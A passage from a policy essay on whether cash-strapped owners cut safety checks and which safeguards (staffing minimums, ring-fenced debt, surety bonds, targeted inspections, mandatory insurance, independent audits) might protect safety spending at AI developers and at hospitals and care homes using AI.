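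AI can also give scarce staff more time. Anthropic's example for its venture is a group of doctors' practices where AI speeds up documentation, billing codes and compliance reviews so that doctors can spend longer with patients. An owner under pressure could instead book more patients for each doctor. Similarly, hospitals admitted more patients without adding doctors when their banks cut back on lending. Compliance reviews are also a safety check, so speeding them up helps only if they still catch problems.

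Large owners can spread a good system quickly, and the restaurant chains that improved after buyouts offer some precedent. According to StartUp Health, General Catalyst has partnerships with more than 27 health systems, which provide close to 15% of American health care. But a faulty update could spread just as quickly. At Summa, HATCo is working with Percepta, which General Catalyst fully owns (HLTH, 2025), to link all eight suppliers' tools into one system. That could make problems easier to spot, but one failure could also disrupt several kinds of work at once, which makes fallback staff more important.

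### How to compare owners

The evidence gives moderate confidence that a company short of cash will cut human review and fallback staff before it cuts the AI system. The system saves money every month, while the checks only cost money until something goes wrong. There is less reason to expect AI to make care worse overall at indebted companies, because better monitoring could outweigh the loss of some checks.

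Researchers could test both predictions by following hospitals with different owners that install the same system, and comparing how deaths and missed diagnoses change at heavily indebted hospitals and at the others. They would also need to know how many alerts each reviewer handles, how often reviewers overrule the system, and how long staff take to switch to manual care when it fails. Without those figures, a hospital that kept all its reviewers but gave them six times as many alerts would appear to have cut nothing.

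## Which safeguards have protected safety spending, and could they work for AI?

The indebted care home chain in the last example would keep its safety checks if a law required them, if its owner had to pay the full cost of a disaster, or if inspectors visited when the chain ran short of money. Governments have tried versions of all three safeguards in other industries, and a rule for Texas oil wells has the best evidence. Current AI laws contain very few such safeguards, so the judgments below about how they would work for AI are inferences.

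### Minimum staffing

Several US states require nursing homes to provide a minimum number of nursing hours per resident. Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied new minimums in California and Ohio. Nursing hours rose by 5% on average, inspectors found fewer severe violations, and some conditions that need intensive nursing improved. But the rules counted an hour from a nursing assistant the same as an hour from a registered nurse, so homes shifted their mix of staff toward assistants. Homes also cut workers whom the rules didn't count, such as housekeepers.

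Matsudaira (2014), in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*, examined the California rule alone. Staffing rose substantially at nursing homes that had been below the minimum, but care did not clearly improve. So a minimum can protect staffing levels without doing much for patients, especially if owners can meet it with the lowest-paid staff.

In 2024 the federal government adopted a rule that addressed part of this problem. It required 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nursing assistants, and a registered nurse on site at all times. The government estimated the cost at $43 billion over ten years, and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. If both estimates are right, each life saved would cost about $330,000, while US agencies commonly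 value a prevented death at more than $10 million.

The staffing minimums never took effect. A federal judge in Texas struck them down in April 2025. In July, Congress blocked their enforcement until 2034, and in December the government repealed them. Nursing homes had argued that they couldn't find or afford the extra nurses.

A similar rule for AI developers might reserve a share of staff or computing power for safety. Developers could meet it by relabeling product work as safety work, or by running many easy tests instead of a few difficult ones, much as nursing homes met their minimum by hiring assistants. A minimum is better suited to companies that use AI, because regulators can count what their reviewers do. For example, a hospital regulator could limit how many AI alerts each nurse reviews per shift.

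### Rules about owners

Massachusetts passed a law in January 2025 in response to Steward's collapse. The state can no longer license an acute care hospital that rents its main campus from a real estate investment trust, though existing leases may continue. Private equity investors must notify the state's Health Policy Commission before certain large deals, including sale-leasebacks. The commission can investigate a deal and refer it to the attorney general, but can't block it.

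The commission can also demand information for up to five years after a deal. Steward sold its buildings about six years after its buyout, so reporting on the original purchase would have ended before the sale. But the sale would have prompted its own review under the new law. The law doesn't cap a hospital's debt, and it is too recent for anyone to have measured its effect on staffing or patients.

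According to AJMC's *Private Equity Oversight Gaps Threaten Patient Safety, ACP Warns* (2026), the American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, proposed broader changes in May 2026. It wants governments to make ownership more transparent, enforce competition law more strictly and protect doctors' decisions from investor pressure. Companies must report a merger to federal regulators in advance only if it is worth more than a set threshold, which was $111.4 million in 2023 and usually rises each year. Private equity firms can stay below the threshold by buying many small practices one at a time. In 28% of metropolitan areas, a single firm has more than 30% of the market in a medical specialty.

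Investors who buy small accounting or IT firms to automate them could avoid review in the same way. Protecting professional judgment may be the most useful of the proposals for AI, because it could give doctors and nurses the right to overrule an AI system or switch it off without asking the owner. These rules would add less at Anthropic, where the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust already limit what outside investors can do.

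Reviews also have a cost. They delay deals and may put off an investor who would have rescued a failing hospital.

### Limits on debt

Thames Water, which supplies London, shows how a debt rule can work as designed and still leave a company in trouble. A group led by the Australian investment firm Macquarie bought it in 2006. By the time Macquarie sold the last of its stake in 2017, Thames Water's debt had risen from £3.4 billion to £10.8 billion.

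British water companies' licenses include *ring-fencing* conditions, which separate a utility's money from its owners' debts. The utility needs permission from Ofwat, the regulator, to lend to its owners or guarantee their loans. It must also keep an investment-grade credit rating, and it faces limits on dividends when its finances weaken.

In April 2024 Thames Water's parent company defaulted. The utility kept running, and the parent's lenders had no claim on its pipes and treatment works. But the ring-fence had not stopped the utility itself from borrowing more than £15 billion. Rating agencies cut its debt to junk that summer, which put it in breach of its license.

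By then Ofwat had few good penalties left, because a fine takes money from a company already short of it. In May 2025 it fined Thames Water £104.5 million over failures in its sewage operations and £18.2 million over improper dividends, and later let the company postpone most of the payment.

A stricter ring-fence did better in Texas. In 2007 private equity firms led by KKR and TPG bought the energy company TXU for about $45 billion. Texas regulators limited the debt of Oncor, the part of TXU that ran the power lines, and independent directors could block its dividends. Oncor also committed to at least $3.6 billion of capital spending over five years. The parent company went bankrupt in 2014, but Oncor did not. This single case shows that Oncor remained financially sound, but it doesn't show that its lines became safer.

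Oncor's terms would suit a hospital or care home chain that relies on AI. Regulators could limit the chain's debt and bar dividends while it was failing to pay for required checks. But owners would then have to put in more of their own money, and some would invest less.

Ring-fencing would do little at Anthropic because its main obligations are its own computing contracts, not a parent's loans. A closer equivalent would be a required minimum cash reserve, such as enough to cover a year of fixed commitments. Anthropic could easily meet that requirement, so the rule would mainly restrict developers with less cash.

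### Making companies prove they can pay

Before 2002, many small oil and gas producers in Texas could avoid paying for the damage they caused. In one two-year period, the state collected only $1.7 million of the $5.2 million in fines it had imposed, mostly because the companies had gone out of business and had no assets. Boomhower (2015) found in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* that the smallest producers, which together pumped a fifth of the state's output, accounted for almost all the abandoned wells and 95% of the rule violations.

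Texas then required every producer to have a bond. Producers could deposit their own money, but 97% of them bought a *surety bond*, an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the producer goes out of business without cleaning up. The insurer charges more to companies it considers risky. In Boomhower's example, a low-risk owner of five average wells would pay about $330 a year, while a high-risk owner would pay $2,475 and might also have to put up collateral.

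Producers had to comply when they next renewed their annual license. The renewal month depended on when the company had first registered, so some faced the rule in January 2002 and others not until December, for reasons unrelated to how careful they were. Boomhower used these differences in timing to separate the effect of the rule from other changes in the industry.

About 6% of the state's 5,300 producers, or roughly 300, left immediately. The exit rate rose to around two-thirds above normal. It increased by about 12 percentage points among the smallest two-fifths of companies and about 5 points among the next two-fifths, but did not increase among the largest fifth. The companies that left tended to have worse environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest four-fifths cut their oil production by about 4% on average.

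Fewer companies abandoned unplugged wells, and blowouts and water pollution violations fell substantially. In the published version, *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that water violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. We would expect this difference if the rule worked by making companies responsible for damage they previously could not afford to pay for.

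The bonds were small for such a large effect. A $25,000 bond could cover up to ten wells, while plugging one well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). At those prices, plugging ten wells would cost at least eight times the bond. The rule probably worked mainly by making insurers examine each company and charge the worst ones more, rather than by paying for cleanup.

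Small bonds still leave the public with large bills. *Managing Environmental Liability* (Shih, Muehlenbachs and colleagues) found that in 11 of 13 states, required bonds did not cover the average cost of plugging an abandoned well. In Texas, the estimated bill for abandoned wells reached a record $202 million in 2026, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026). Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more wells at risk of abandonment, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), by the environmental advocacy group EDF.

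Companies can also sell a liability to someone who will never pay it. A study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states found, according to its NBER summary, that idle wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had not. The plugging rate was especially low at small companies. Some of these sales make economic sense, because small companies can keep a weak well producing for longer, but others may let a rich company avoid the cost of cleaning up.

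For AI, bonds would make the most difference at small developers and at companies that use AI in dangerous work. At the 2% rate that low-risk oil producers paid, a $20 billion bond would cost a developer $400 million a year. That is about 0.6% of Anthropic's annual revenue, but more than many start-ups earn. A bond requirement could therefore drive out careful small developers along with reckless ones. A large developer might also avoid the requirement by licensing a risky model to a thinly financed company, as oil companies do by selling old wells to such companies.

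An AI bond's guarantee would also be harder to define. An inspector can check whether a company has plugged a well, but no similar check can establish that a model will never help someone commit a disastrous attack.

### Inspecting companies under strain

On December 19, 2005, a Chalk's Ocean Airways seaplane lost its right wing shortly after takeoff from Miami, killing all 20 people on board. The airline had failed to find and properly repair fatigue cracks in the wing, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not corrected the airline's poor maintenance. The accident led the National Transportation Safety Board to ask how the government supervised airlines in financial trouble. *Oversight of Air Carriers Experiencing Financial Difficulty* (Groff, 2008) describes that supervision.

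The Department of Transportation judged whether an airline was financially fit, and the FAA judged whether it was safe. Before the crash, a department analyst learned that Chalk's had canceled several flights for maintenance and improperly moved passengers to another carrier. The analyst asked the FAA inspector about the airline's safety record. After hearing the inspector's reply, and because another company might soon buy Chalk's, the analyst postponed a decision. The FAA did not increase its inspections, though its own guidance suggested it should.

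Earlier in 2005, the department's inspector general had found that few FAA inspectors asked for financial data, and that those who did often waited until an airline was already making changes in response to its losses. One airline's bankruptcy took six months to appear in the inspectors' database.

In March 2006 the FAA introduced a system for scoring airlines. One part covers whether an airline has postponed discretionary spending such as training, sold or leased back assets, or lost valuable suppliers. An airline with all three problems scores 1 or 2 on this part, and one with none scores at least 8. Inspectors add this to scores for safety and the workforce, and they must reassess the airline's risks if the total is low. Steward Health Care had at least two of these problems, since it sold its buildings and suppliers repossessed its equipment.

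There is little evidence that this targeting prevents accidents. Groff found that no financial measure reliably predicts an unsafe airline. In one study, a one-letter difference in an airline's bond rating was associated with a 10% difference in accidents and incidents, but only the largest airlines have bond ratings. The FAA once kept a list of "distressed carriers" but dropped it because it could not defend the ratings. Success would also be hard to detect, because if inspectors watch struggling airlines closely enough to keep them safe, researchers will find no link between finances and accidents.

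An inspector could check whether an AI developer's safety staff are leaving, its safety teams are losing computing power, or it has dropped its outside testers. Selling and leasing back assets would be a poor warning sign, because Anthropic rents most of its equipment even when it has plenty of cash. The main cost would be employing skilled inspectors. The FAA found that its risk-based system needed more of them for each airline.

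The METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed OpenAI's monitoring needed three weeks and deep access to find its gaps. A regulator could not review every company that closely all the time, so it might make sense to start with those under financial strain, as long as rich companies still got regular inspections.

### Insurance

Insurance can make a company less careful. Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that it can also make a company more careful if the insurer has enough at stake. The insurer can inspect the company, charge less to customers who take good precautions, pay for safety research and refuse to cover reckless customers. Insurance improves safety overall when these efforts reduce risk more than the carelessness it encourages adds to it.

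American Nuclear Insurers, the model for this safeguard, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases part of its price on what the engineers find. Boomhower cites another encouraging study, which found that leaks from underground storage tanks fell in seven states after tank owners had to buy insurance. Insurance has worked less well against frequent, minor pollution, and sometimes seems to have increased it.

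Shavell's example of the $100,000 policy suggests that companies have little reason to buy this cover voluntarily, so Trout wants the government to require it, but only for catastrophes. A single specialized insurer would cover the main developers. An insurer with many competitors has less reason to pay for safety research, because rivals can take over its customers once those customers have become safer. The single insurer would ideally be a *mutual*, which its customers own. Trout would also bar developers from using an insurer they own alone.

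Trout acknowledges that if courts judge a developer by normal industry practice, a single insurer can hold down claims by keeping that practice undemanding. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which applies however careful the developer was.

The largest problem for insurance is the size of the possible harm. Trout puts the limit of commercial insurance for one company at about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, which must also cover fires, storms and all their other risks. These limits are consistent with Anthropic's warning to investors, reported by Nolan, that the whole industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Even smaller claims can exceed a company's cover. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster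 could be too big*).

An insurer could still make developers more careful without being able to compensate every victim, but its own incentive to do so would be weak. The earlier precaution, which lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, would prevent $10 billion in expected losses, but the insurer would save only 0.1% of the amount it could actually pay out.

| Who benefits | Most they can lose | Value of the precaution to them |
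|---|---|---|
| Society | $10 trillion | $10 billion |
| Anthropic's shareholders | $1.23 trillion | $1.23 billion |
| An insurer with a $20 billion limit | $20 billion | $20 million |

The insurer has less to lose from the disaster than the shareholders do, but it gains nothing from an early release, may be less optimistic than a company's founders and can compare several developers. Trout similarly argues that the race for customers and founders' overconfidence matter more than an inability to pay. Trout suspects that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if each company had to keep $20 billion in cash.

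Anthropic's finances have since strengthened that argument. In 2025 Trout thought a sudden $20 billion liability could plausibly bankrupt the company. According to Mowshowitz, it had more than six times that much cash even before its stock listing. A required policy would therefore add little to Anthropic's ability to pay, and the insurer's inspections would be more valuable than its coverage. The coverage could still matter a great deal for poorer developers.

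### What AI rules require now

| Rule | Starts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 |
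| White House accord (voluntary) | Signed September 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 |

The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first three laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have accepted the accord's deadline. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

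None of the four laws appears to set a minimum safety budget, require reserves or insurance, or call for closer checks when a developer runs short of money. The main duties in the California and New York laws apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares small companies the paperwork. But in Texas the small companies caused most of the trouble, and developers with little revenue are also the least able to pay for harm. The laws also apply to developers, so they don't stop a care home from dismissing the people who check its AI system.

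SB 53 indirectly gives safety spending some protection. It bars large developers from making false statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, and requires them to publish and justify any major change to those frameworks. If OpenAI had included its promise of 20% of its computing power in such a framework, it would have had to keep the promise, explain publicly why it was dropping it, or risk a penalty. But the law doesn't require developers to promise any particular amount.

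Audits could protect monitoring and testing more directly, because an auditor can see work that customers can't. Their reliability depends largely on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

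Under the White House accord, developers hire their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat normally did. An independent body could instead assign the auditors and charge developers for the audits.

The auditors would also need figures on a company's safety work. Chakravorti proposes that AI companies publish a second prospectus, about risks to the public. It could include the number of safety staff, their share of the company's computing power, and the share of internal AI activity that the company monitors. Auditors could then check whether those numbers fall after a bad quarter or a failed funding round. Developers presumably track most of these figures already, so reporting them should cost far less than a required safety budget. It would also leave companies free to find cheaper ways to be safe.
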